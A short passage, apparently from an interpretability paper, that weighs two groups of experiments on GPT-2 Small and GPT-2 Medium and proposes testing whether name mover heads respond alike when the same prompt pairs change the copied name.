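The second group's results suggest which features of a prompt to record, such as the position of the item in question. The first group gives much less support for leaving out S-nodes, because none of its experiments set a role to the same value in two networks and compared the effects on their outputs. For the name movers of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, such a test would use the same pairs of prompts to change which name the heads copy in each network, then check whether the logit difference responds in the same way.
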